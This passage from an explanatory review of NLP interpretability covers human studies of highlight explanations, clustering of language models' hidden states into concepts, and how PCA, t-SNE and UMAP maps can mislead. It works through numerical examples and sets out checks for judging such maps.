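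Ten people used the tool to make explanations, and four machine learning specialists then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and a SHAP variant. The specialists preferred the version made by a person 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and the SHAP variant's 8%. The comparison measured only their preferences, since nobody had to predict or change the model's answers. People who choose their own groups may also stop once the picture confirms what they expected. To counter this, the tool plots how the model's answer changes as it deletes or restores the highlighted parts.

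Choosing a better unit to highlight may not be enough for many users. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations for detecting fake reviews. The vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, although a few thought it could save time. Participants wanted fewer highlights, with notes explaining why the words mattered. Saliency scores don't contain those reasons, so someone would have to write the notes and test their faithfulness separately.

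### Confidence, trust and reliance

Explanations can make readers more confident in their predictions without making the predictions much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted a model's answers with and without its written explanations. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Highlights might affect confidence less than written explanations do, but the result shows why researchers should measure confidence and accuracy separately.

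People's ratings of an explanation are not a reliable measure of what they learn from it. Of the five methods in Hase and Bansal's study, LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, but improved people's predictions by only 1 percentage point. In the *CafGa* study, the four participants without machine learning experience rated the tool lower for ease of use than the six with experience (3.0 out of 7 compared with 5.0), but higher for help in understanding the model (6.3 compared with 5.8). They may have learned more, since they had more to learn, but only a test of what they could predict would show whether they did.

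Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and reliance is whether the person acts on its answers. Relying more on a model improves decisions when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong, so better decisions do not prove that people understand the model, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the tool that colours random words. Highlights do not always affect trust. Arora and colleagues cite a study in which none of the explanations changed how much participants trusted a model that guessed people's ages from photographs.

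Sun's thesis includes a study of how people check an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants saw a claim, the verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could click to open two passages of evidence. Most people preferred to check the evidence themselves. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

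Participants who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more. People who already trust an AI may be more interested in its explanations, so this does not show that explanations cause reliance. Colouring the evidence might help a careful reader find the right sentence sooner, but it might also give a trusting reader a reason to skip the rest.

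## Grouping a model's internal representations into clusters

Highlighting can show that a word mattered, but not how the model represented it. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Saliency highlighting colours the word the same way in each case, but its hidden state differs because it depends on the surrounding words. If that hidden state lies among those of other verbs, the model has probably represented "trump" as a verb. Clustering algorithms search for such groups of hidden states automatically.

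### Which vectors to group

A cluster plot uses either one vector for each word or one for each text. To represent a whole text, classifiers such as BERT add a special classification token and calculate the label from its final hidden state. Text-generating models usually lack this token, so researchers use the last token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all tokens.

The clusters can differ greatly depending on the layer. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify film reviews and grouped its vectors into 400 clusters at each layer. They called a cluster negative or positive if more than 90% of its tokens came from sentences with that label, and mixed otherwise.

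| Layer | Negative clusters | Positive clusters | Mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input embeddings) | 45 | 0 | 355 |
| 6 | 45 | 1 | 354 |
| 8 | 116 | 25 | 259 |
| 9 | 226 | 126 | 48 |
| 12 (last) | 254 | 126 | 20 |

Someone who saw only layer 6 would conclude that the model hardly separates praise from criticism. At layer 12 the separation is almost complete.

### How a few large numbers can decide the distance

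Clustering methods usually measure how close two vectors are by squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. An entry with much larger values than the rest can determine the clusters on its own. For example, two entries of a model's hidden states might be (1, 100) for "good", (1, 130) for "great" and (−1, 102) for "awful" (invented numbers), where the first entry reflects sentiment. The squared distance from "good" to "great" is 0² + 30² = 900, but from "good" to "awful" it is only 2² + 2² = 8, so the method groups "good" with "awful".

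Standardizing the vectors corrects this. A program subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the entry varies across the collection. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 20, the two squared distances become 1.5² = 2.25 and 4² + 0.1² = 16.01, so "good" is now closer to "great".

Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, can also be misleadingly high when both vectors share a large entry. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding a third entry of 10 to both raises it to 100/101, or about 0.99, but leaves their Euclidean distance unchanged.

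In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this problem in all four transformers they tested. In XLNet's last layer, one entry averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. When they removed the entry that contributed most, the similarities calculated from the remaining entries explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones, and only 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. Standardizing the vectors brought the similarities closer to people's judgements of word similarity.

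Newer models also have very large entries, but their size varies by model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the largest values concentrate at a single token position and hardly change between texts, so leaving that token out of the clustering may help.

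### Ward's method and K-means

Ward's method starts with every vector in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the averages of their clusters. As *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) describes, the merging stops when a chosen number of clusters, K, remains. Merging clusters A and B, with n_A and n_B members, costs

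cost = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × squared distance between their averages

For the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 1), merging the first two adds (1 × 1)/2 × 1² = 0.5 to the total squared distance between the points and their cluster averages. Merging the last two also adds 0.5. The new clusters have averages (0, 0.5) and (5, 0.5), so merging them would add (2 × 2)/4 × 5² = 25. The jump from 0.5 to 25 suggests stopping at two clusters.

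Real hidden states may not have such a clear jump. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried two standard methods for finding the right number of clusters, including one that looks for a jump, and neither was reliable. They chose 1,000 clusters because this produced few clusters with more than 1,000 tokens and few with under five different words. They therefore chose a number that made the clusters convenient to read, and BERT may have no natural number of groups.

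Ward's method also needs a lot of memory, because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of vectors. Dalvi and colleagues put it at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. They started with about 5 million tokens of news text and kept 210,000, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. A word as common as "not" would therefore be missing from their clusters.

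K-means takes less computation. It places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, repeating the last two steps until nothing changes. The result can depend on where the centres start. With the four points above and starting centres at (2.5, 0) and (2.5, 1), K-means groups (0, 0) with (5, 0) and (0, 1) with (5, 1). It stops there, with a total squared distance of 25, although grouping (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (5, 0) with (5, 1) would give a total of 1.

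*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that K-means assumes roughly spherical clusters of similar size. Language rarely fits this, since a few words are very common and most are rare. In experiments on speech in three languages, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that merging clusters from the bottom up recovered the vocabulary better than K-means did. Ward's method also works from the bottom up, but like K-means it keeps the total squared distance within clusters low, so it also favours compact groups.

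### From clusters to an explanation of one prediction

Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses clusters to explain single predictions:

1. It runs the classifier on its training texts and stores the hidden states of the words. It skips words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 occurrences of each of the others, plus the classification token of every text.
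2. It clusters these hidden states with Ward's method.
3. For a new text, it scores the tokens with integrated gradients and selects the highest-scoring ones until they cover half of the total attribution. With scores of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, it would select the first two.
4. A simple classifier, trained on the stored hidden states and their cluster numbers, assigns each selected token to a cluster.
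5. The method shows the words in that cluster as the explanation. If the selected token is the classification token, it shows five randomly chosen sentences from the cluster instead. ChatGPT then writes a short summary of what the cluster and the new text have in common.

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) reimplemented LACOAT with 400 clusters and 500 integration steps from a zero baseline. The original study used the same settings for film reviews, but 600 clusters for parts of speech and toxic comments.

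The integrated gradients scores may be wrong, as the earlier tests showed, and step 4 may assign a hidden state to the wrong cluster. In the last layer of BERT on film reviews, it assigned 68% of held-out hidden states to the right cluster, though the right cluster was among its top five choices for 94%. Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to clusters lying close together in that layer.

In one example, BERT labelled a negative sentence positive. The cluster contained both positive and negative sentences, with phrases such as "manages to charm" and "never quite lives up to its promise". A reader could take this mixture as a hint that the label was unreliable. Highlighted words alone might not have provided that hint.

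Four people then judged explanations of 50 predictions. By majority vote, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's summary helped in 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered them in 4. The summary helped in only one of the 22 cases where the model was wrong, when an explanation would be most useful. These ratings of helpfulness don't measure what people learned.

### Learning the clusters instead

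Two later methods replace Ward's method with vector quantization. A small network learns a codebook, a list of K vectors, and represents each hidden state by the nearest entry. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state from that entry alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so each entry comes to represent a group of hidden states similar enough to share a reconstruction. This resembles K-means, except that the first network can transform the vectors before grouping them.

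In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the time and memory used by their method, VQLC, with those used by older methods. For 500,000 vectors from a Qwen model, VQLC took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, while K-means took seven minutes and 17.5 GB. LACOAT's clustering took about three and a half hours for 100,000 vectors, needed 229 GB for 200,000, and failed on larger sets.

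Garg and colleagues' method, CLVQ-VAE, uses the codebook to reconstruct the hidden states at layer 12 of BERT or RoBERTa from those at layer 8, so the codebook entries should capture what carries over between the two layers. The reconstructing network also receives the layer 8 vectors in a form that has not passed through the codebook, so it may use information that does not appear in any cluster.

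In a test of whether people could read the results, 14 participants guessed the model's labels for 19 film-review sentences. For each sentence, they saw only a word cloud of the cluster behind its most important token. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's clusters and 54% with LACOAT's, where guessing would give about 50%. This shows that the newer CLVQ-VAE clusters separate the labels more clearly, but people can guess the label from a word cloud full of complaints whether or not it shows why the model chose that label.

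### Code models

Clusters can be especially useful for programming languages, where one symbol often has several functions. The character "<" can compare two numbers, open a type declaration or be part of the "<?" that begins a block of PHP code. If a model identifies a program as PHP and the explanation highlights "<", the reader cannot tell which function the model detected. Finding "<" in a cluster with ">", "==" and "!=" would suggest that the model treated it as a comparison operator.

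Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the LACOAT procedure to CodeBERT, a model trained on code, but used K-means with 350 clusters because Ward's method was too computationally demanding. Three researchers with programming experience evaluated explanations of the model's predictions about which language a program was written in. They judged the top token enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases. The cluster helped in 48.6% of cases, including 37.0% in which the token alone was not enough. In almost 39% of cases, the token was not enough and the cluster did not help. The participants already knew the prediction and also saw a language model's description of the cluster, so the study measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

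Sharma and colleagues also edited programs without changing what the programs do, and compared cluster membership before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both versions, so {a, b, c, d} and {b, c, d, e} have an overlap of 3/5. The average overlap was 0.71, falling to about 0.67 when they renamed variables and as low as 0.53 when they reordered statements. They call the clusters robust, but an auditor might worry that renaming a variable can noticeably change a cluster.

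### Who names a cluster

Dalvi and colleagues asked three people to name 279 of their BERT clusters, showing them the sentences in which the words occurred. The annotators found 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful and used 174 different labels. Some clusters were surprisingly specific, such as one for decimal numbers used as percentages and another for decimal numbers used for sums of money. However, people are good at finding patterns in lists, so it would be useful to know how many randomly assembled groups the same annotators would have called meaningful.

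A cluster's label can also imply something that its members don't all share. Dalvi and colleagues gave the label "feminine roles" to a cluster that contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff uncovering an error, which mentioned no woman. They conclude that BERT associates such work with women and warn about bias. That may be true, but "family and household" would fit these words equally well without suggesting bias, so the word list alone is not enough to choose between the two labels.

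New examples can test whether a cluster's name fits. If "The soup was cold" also falls into the "negated praise" cluster from the first section, "complaints" would be a better name. If "The wine was not bad" falls into it, the cluster may just reflect negation.

Language models can name clusters faster, with the same risk. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label clusters without showing it the surrounding code, it called "<" an "Opening Bracket" where the symbol limited a type. After they added context and examples, a single expert accepted 95.8% of its labels. That expert preferred its descriptions of what the code did to those of student annotators in 83.2% of cases, but preferred its labels for grammatical role in only 38.4%. In the LACOAT study, people found ChatGPT's summary of the cluster accurate in only 22 of 50 cases. Yu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT would justify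 a wrong label if told that the model had predicted it, so they left the predicted label out of its instructions.

### Whether the model uses the similarity

Two tokens in the same cluster have similar hidden states, but the model may not use that similarity. Suppose the four points from the Ward example are hidden states and the model calculates its score as 2 × (second entry) − 1. Ward's method groups the points by their first entry, which doesn't affect the score. As a result, the members of each cluster get opposite labels, and (0, 0) and (5, 0) get the same label even though they are in different clusters.

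Timkey and van Schijndel set individual entries in language models' hidden states to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The entries that dominated cosine similarity were not those that mattered most to the predictions. Clusters based on cosine similarity can therefore mostly reflect entries that have little influence on the output.

To find out whether a cluster matters, researchers remove it from a hidden state and see what happens to the output. They usually represent the cluster by the average of its members, v. LACOAT's test subtracts v from the hidden state h. The later studies remove only the part of h that points in the same direction as v:

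h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) × v

Yu and colleagues applied the subtraction test to the classification token in RoBERTa's last layer. It changed 44% of the labels for film reviews and 46% for toxic comments, but only 9% in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 1% of the labels in each task.

This shows that the clusters contain information the final classifier uses, but not that a cluster's particular theme mattered. At this layer, 380 of the 400 film-review clusters were almost entirely positive or negative, so subtracting the average of nearly any cluster with the same label might have had a similar effect. A random vector is a weak comparison because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, it almost always points in a direction unrelated to the label.

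For a stricter comparison, Garg and colleagues also removed the direction of a different codebook entry. They trained a small separate classifier on the sentence vectors and measured its accuracy after each removal.

| Model and task | Nothing removed | Matching entry removed | Another entry removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 88% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
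| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91% | 61% | 89% | 91% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 73% | 10% | 29% | 69% |
| Qwen, news topics | 89% | 75% | 71% | 89% |

Removing the matching entry did more damage than removing another entry in eight of the nine combinations tested, all except Qwen on news topics. But removing another entry often did considerable damage too. The comparison also somewhat favours the matching entry, because the researchers were more likely to pick other entries that were far from it. Comparing it with a nearby entry that had the same label would have been a harder test.

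The 6% accuracy on film reviews is strange because, with two labels, a classifier that had lost all information about sentiment should still be right about half the time. This classifier gets nearly every label backwards, so the removal must have done more than erase information. The vectors may have a large part in common. Suppose h is (10, 1) and v is (10, 2), where the first entry is large in every text and a positive second entry means a positive review. Then h · v is 102 and v · v is 104, and removing the direction of v from h leaves about (0.19, −0.96). The review now looks negative, although h and v agreed about the sentiment. Like the results of deleting words, such a result is hard to interpret because the altered vector is unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

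Another limitation is that the errors of a separate classifier show that the direction carries information about the label, but not that the language model relies on it. In the 2026 study, Yu and colleagues instead measured the effect on the model's own output. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence for film reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they removed the cluster's direction in the last layer.

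| Clusters from | RoBERTa | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.493 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| K-means | 0.499 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| LACOAT | 0.484 | 0.041 | 0.063 |

The three methods hardly differ on RoBERTa, which was trained specifically for the task. VQLC did better on the two text-generating models, but the effects on those models were small. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Removing VQLC's directions changed 37% of Llama's labels but changed its confidence by only 0.06, possibly because Llama's scores for the two labels were already close.

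Removal tests are also little help in choosing the right number of clusters. RoBERTa's confidence on news topics changed by 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712 with codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 entries, although the pictures would have very different levels of detail.

Both tests on the models' own outputs removed directions in the last layer, where only the final calculation of the label remains, so they cannot show whether the model uses a cluster found in a middle layer. Testing that would require removing the cluster's direction in that layer, running the remaining layers, and comparing the effect with that of removing a nearby cluster with the same label.

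## Drawing embeddings as a two-dimensional map

Researchers often draw all the vectors as a map, with one point for each text or token, instead of listing the members of each cluster. A hidden state can have thousands of entries, but a point on the map has only two coordinates, so the map leaves out some information. The most common methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, differ in what they leave out. None of them uses labels, so researchers colour the points afterwards, for example by the model's prediction.

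### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and uses each vector's position along it as the horizontal coordinate. For the vertical coordinate, it uses the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first.

PCA can discard the information a model uses. The four hidden states from the previous section were (0, 0), (0, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 1). Their first entries have a variance of 6.25 and their second entries 0.25, so if PCA reduces them to one dimension, it keeps the first entry, which accounts for 96% of the variation. But the model in that example calculated its score, and therefore every label, from the second entry alone, which PCA drops.

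PCA drops some directions without stretching or bending the rest, so two points are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map. Points that are close together on the map may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out, so clusters that are separate in the original space can overlap on the map.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), gives priority to keeping neighbours together. It first turns the distances from each point i into probabilities of picking each other point j as a neighbour:

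p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors, and σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose A and B are complaints and C and D are positive reviews, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 4 between the pairs. If σ is 1, B has a probability of 0.69 of being A's neighbor, and C and D have 0.15 each.

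The user does not set σ directly but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −sum over j of p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The perplexity for A is about 2.3, so its three unequal probabilities are as spread out as 2.3 equal ones. The program adjusts σ for each point until the perplexity matches the user's choice, typically between 5 and 50. Points in crowded regions get a smaller σ than points in sparse regions, which tends to even out differences in density on the map.

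The program then averages the two directions and divides by the number of points n, so that the values for all ordered pairs add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

It calculates similar values for the points on the map, where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two drawn points:

qᵢⱼ = [1 / (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)] / sum of the same expression over all pairs

This formula uses a different curve because two dimensions have too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a page only three can. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. An earlier version of the method used exp(−D²) on the map, which squashed clusters together in the middle. The new curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. Before division by the total, a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a map distance of 0.83 on the old curve and 1.0 on the new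 one. For a similarity of 0.01, the distance rises from about 2.1 to 10. Close neighbours therefore hardly move, while less similar points end up much further apart, which opens gaps between clusters.

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, compare PCA and t-SNE maps of ten clusters in ten dimensions. The clusters overlap heavily on the PCA map but are separate on the t-SNE map. Their arrangement on the t-SNE map means little, though, because the clusters are all equally far apart in the data.

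Finally, the program moves the drawn points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of values:

mismatch = sum over all pairs of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with p = 0.10 and q = 0.01 adds 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the mismatch. With the values swapped, the pair adds nothing directly, but it raises the mismatch indirectly because the q values must add up to 1 and less is left for the true neighbours. Drawing neighbours far apart therefore raises the mismatch much more than drawing distant points close together. The usual program starts from random positions and stops when no small move reduces the mismatch, so two runs can produce different maps.

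### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, proposed a method that starts by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. In the version of the formulas in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), the strength of a link from i to j is

vⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10.0 and 10.2 and σ is 0.2, the strengths are 1 and 0.37. Distances of 1.0 and 1.2 give the same strengths, so the links record how the neighbours compare with each other but not how far away they all are.

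UMAP combines the strengths in the two directions as v = vⱼ|ᵢ + vᵢ|ⱼ − vⱼ|ᵢvᵢ|ⱼ. On the map, the corresponding strength is w = 1 / (1 + aD²ᵇ), where a and b depend on a setting for how tightly points may be packed. The program then reduces

mismatch = sum over all pairs of v log(v / w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − w))

UMAP pulls linked points together and pushes unlinked points apart. Like t-SNE, it distorts distances between clusters to preserve neighbourhoods. The two methods are closely related. Coda and colleagues cite a study in which increasing the attractive forces in t-SNE produced a range of maps that included UMAP's.

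### Different data, same map

The four reviews show how t-SNE can lose information before it draws anything. Adding 100 to every squared distance raises them to 101 within the pairs and 104 between them. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies both the numerator and denominator by exp(−50), which cancels out. The probabilities are still 0.69 and 0.15, so the drawing step gets the same input.

Adding 100 to the squared distance between every pair of reviews has the same effect as adding one new entry to the embeddings for each review, set to √50 in that review's embedding and 0 in the others. Embeddings that contain a lot of detail specific to each text might have distances like these.

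The silhouette score measures how strongly a set of points is clustered. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the average distance within the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means hardly any separation.

| | Distance within pairs | Distance between pairs | Silhouette score |
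|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| After adding 100 to the squared distances | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |
| Best t-SNE map of either | 0.00 | 1.87 | 1.00 |

The best map places A exactly on top of B and C on top of D, which reproduces the probabilities perfectly. A reader would see two sharply separated groups, even if the embeddings of the four reviews were almost equally spaced.

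Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for essentially any set of points divided into groups, there is another set with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps, at every perplexity, whose groups are as weakly separated as one likes. Even a perfectly clustered map therefore does not show how strong the clusters are in the data. They also proved that tiny changes in the distances between points can greatly change the map. When they changed the distances between 200 equally spaced points by no more than about 1%, they got strikingly different maps depending on how they made the changes.

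Their other main theorem is about outliers, points that are far from all the rest. In the data, the gap between an outlier and the other points can be a thousand times the width of the group they form. On a t-SNE map of a large collection, the gap can be at most about 3.27 times the group's width on the map (or 3.27 units, if the group is less than one unit wide). This is because a point's neighbour probabilities always add up to 1, however far away the neighbours are, so t-SNE has to place the point near others. In their experiments, the gap on the map was seldom more than 0.2 times the group's width.

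Bergam and colleagues also tested real data:

- **Cells:** They made an altered copy of a dataset of 2,638 cells, with much weaker clusters. The t-SNE maps of the two were difficult to tell apart.
- **Fraud:** In 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in.
- **News:** They embedded 2,225 BBC articles on five topics with RoBERTa. Adding 220 artificial points placed between the articles halved the map's silhouette score for the topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them.

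The cell data was altered specifically to make t-SNE produce a misleading map, so it does not show how much an ordinary map exaggerates. The alteration also kept the order of the distances, so the map still correctly showed which cells were most alike. But nearly equal distances are common in data with many dimensions, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. UMAP had similar weaknesses in some smaller experiments, although an added constant does have some effect on its maps. It was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single artificial point but tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE put them at the edge.

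### Reading too much into the picture

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, used simple data to show how t-SNE maps can mislead. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them about the same size. They also mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed these distances well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well. When they mapped 500 random points at a perplexity of 2, the map appeared to show dramatic clusters, although the data had none.

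Such misreadings can matter outside research. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes the criticism of a large American genome study that published a UMAP map of its volunteers, coloured by self-reported race. The map seemed to show clearly defined groups, and critics said it falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, a paper for IEEE VIS 2026, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers compared what each paper used its map for with earlier evidence about what the method does well. Many papers used t-SNE or UMAP to judge cluster distance, cluster density or class separation, although PCA is more suitable for these tasks. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of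 method. The review counts unsuitable uses but does not show how often they led to wrong conclusions.

Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who use such maps in their research. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated clusters, and four said they did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize any other method. Adjusting the settings by hand is a particular problem when the map is meant to explain a model to someone else, who sees only the version its maker liked best.

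Eight specialists in these methods agreed that the misuse continues despite years of warnings. Five partly blamed the well-made software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes them easier to find and run than the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues suggested, with some reluctance, letting software choose the method and settings for each task.

The problem also occurs outside visualization research. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* and found that misinterpretation was common.

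### What the maps do well

Despite these problems, t-SNE and UMAP are among the better methods for spotting clusters. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which people identified clusters most accurately on maps made with these two methods. Bergam and colleagues cite mathematical proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE draws clusters separately if they are roughly spherical and far enough apart in the data.

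A t-SNE map is guaranteed to show clusters that are strong enough, but it may show weak ones too. Real data may also fail to meet the conditions for this guarantee. In a 2021 study that Bergam and colleagues describe, t-SNE did not show the clusters in several well-clustered datasets, even after reasonable adjustments to the settings.

t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. This exaggerates weak clusters, but it can also reveal real ones hidden by noise, because random noise in hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

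*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) reports that UMAP can distort the shape of a set of document embeddings but generally preserves its clusters. In a test on documents with known topics, the topic clusters were still visible on the map. But those embeddings had only three dimensions, so UMAP had far less to leave out than it would with a language model's embeddings.

The evidence on outliers conflicts. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding them, based on the same user study, while Bergam and colleagues consider t-SNE unsuitable. They may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. The theorem rules out seeing how unusual a point is, but not seeing that it lies slightly outside a cluster. Since t-SNE also hid the frauds, measuring distances in the original space is a safer way to find unusual texts.

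### A map coloured by a model's predictions

Suppose a developer maps 10,000 restaurant reviews by their hidden states at one layer and colours each point by the label the model predicted. A region where the colours mix may contain reviews that the model hardly distinguishes at that layer. A small, separate cluster might be reviews in Spanish, or hundreds of copies of the same advertisement. If the developer instead colours the points by the labels people gave the reviews, a "positive" point surrounded by complaints may be a labelling mistake.

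Each of these patterns is a reason to read the reviews. The map isn't enough to determine what caused the pattern, because drawing the embeddings in two dimensions may have placed two separate groups together or split a single one.

The map also doesn't explain why the model gave a particular review its label, because the model may not use the similarity that the map shows. The islands might reflect the type of food, while the label depends on a direction that the map leaves out, as in the PCA example. The borders between colours don't show the model's decision rule either, because the drawing method doesn't use the labels.

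A classifier's last layer tends to separate inputs by the label the classifier will predict, so a map of that layer coloured by predicted label will usually show cleanly separated clusters even if many of the predictions are wrong.

### Checks to ask for

A reader can ask for the same map from several runs and with several settings, since a cluster that appears only once deserves little trust. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that UMAP maps of GPT-2's hidden states looked much the same in every run. Its maps of a Llama model's hidden states contained outliers, and the researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

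A pattern can also persist across many settings and still depend on the method. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) subtracted the embeddings of word pairs such as opposites and synonyms and mapped the differences. UMAP drew a swirl for all five embedding models and across various settings, but the swirl mostly disappeared with t-SNE, PCA or cosine distance. Luisto argues that it reflects real structure because it appears in such different models. K-means clustering gives this some support, since for one older model it classified 89% of test pairs correctly on the map, compared with 60% without the map. However, this result supports the grouping of the pairs, not the shape of the swirl, which remains unexplained.

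The simplest way to check a claim about particular texts is to list their nearest neighbours in the original space. If only three of a review's ten nearest neighbours on the map are also among its ten nearest by hidden state, the map represents that part of the data poorly. Trustworthiness, a common score, measures how well the whole map avoids such false neighbours, and continuity measures how well it keeps true neighbours together. Stress measures errors in the map's distances.

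Such scores can also guide the choice of settings. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried 3 to 12 neighbours in UMAP when mapping three models' hidden states, and chose the number with the highest trustworthiness. Positive, neutral and negative sentiments formed fairly coherent groups, both in the UMAP maps and with a method that preserves overall distances. Choosing settings by a score is better than choosing the prettiest picture, and agreement between the two methods makes the groups more credible.

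If the expected groups don't appear on the map, they may have been missing from the data or lost in the drawing. To help tell which, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the links between neighbours before the program draws anything. For each point, precision is the share of the total link strength that goes to points with the same label. A positive review with links of 0.5 and 0.3 to other positive reviews and 0.2 to a negative one has a precision of 0.8. Recall is the share of all points with the same label that it is linked to. If precision is low, a drawing based on those links can't be expected to separate the labels. If precision and recall are both high but the labels still mix on the map, the drawing step probably caused the problem.

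No single score is enough, because each favors a particular kind of map. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, tested several scores on five nested hollow spheres. The silhouette score ranked the UMAP map best, although that map showed the spheres as separate blobs. The score they propose compares the angles between points in different groups before and after drawing, and it ranked a map that kept more of the nesting above UMAP's.

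Another option is a method whose steps are easier to follow. Coda and colleagues cluster the vectors in the original space, draw each cluster separately, and then move and rotate the drawings to match the distances between clusters as closely as possible. The user can see where the clusters came from and choose how much extra space to put between them. The result still depends on the clustering being right.

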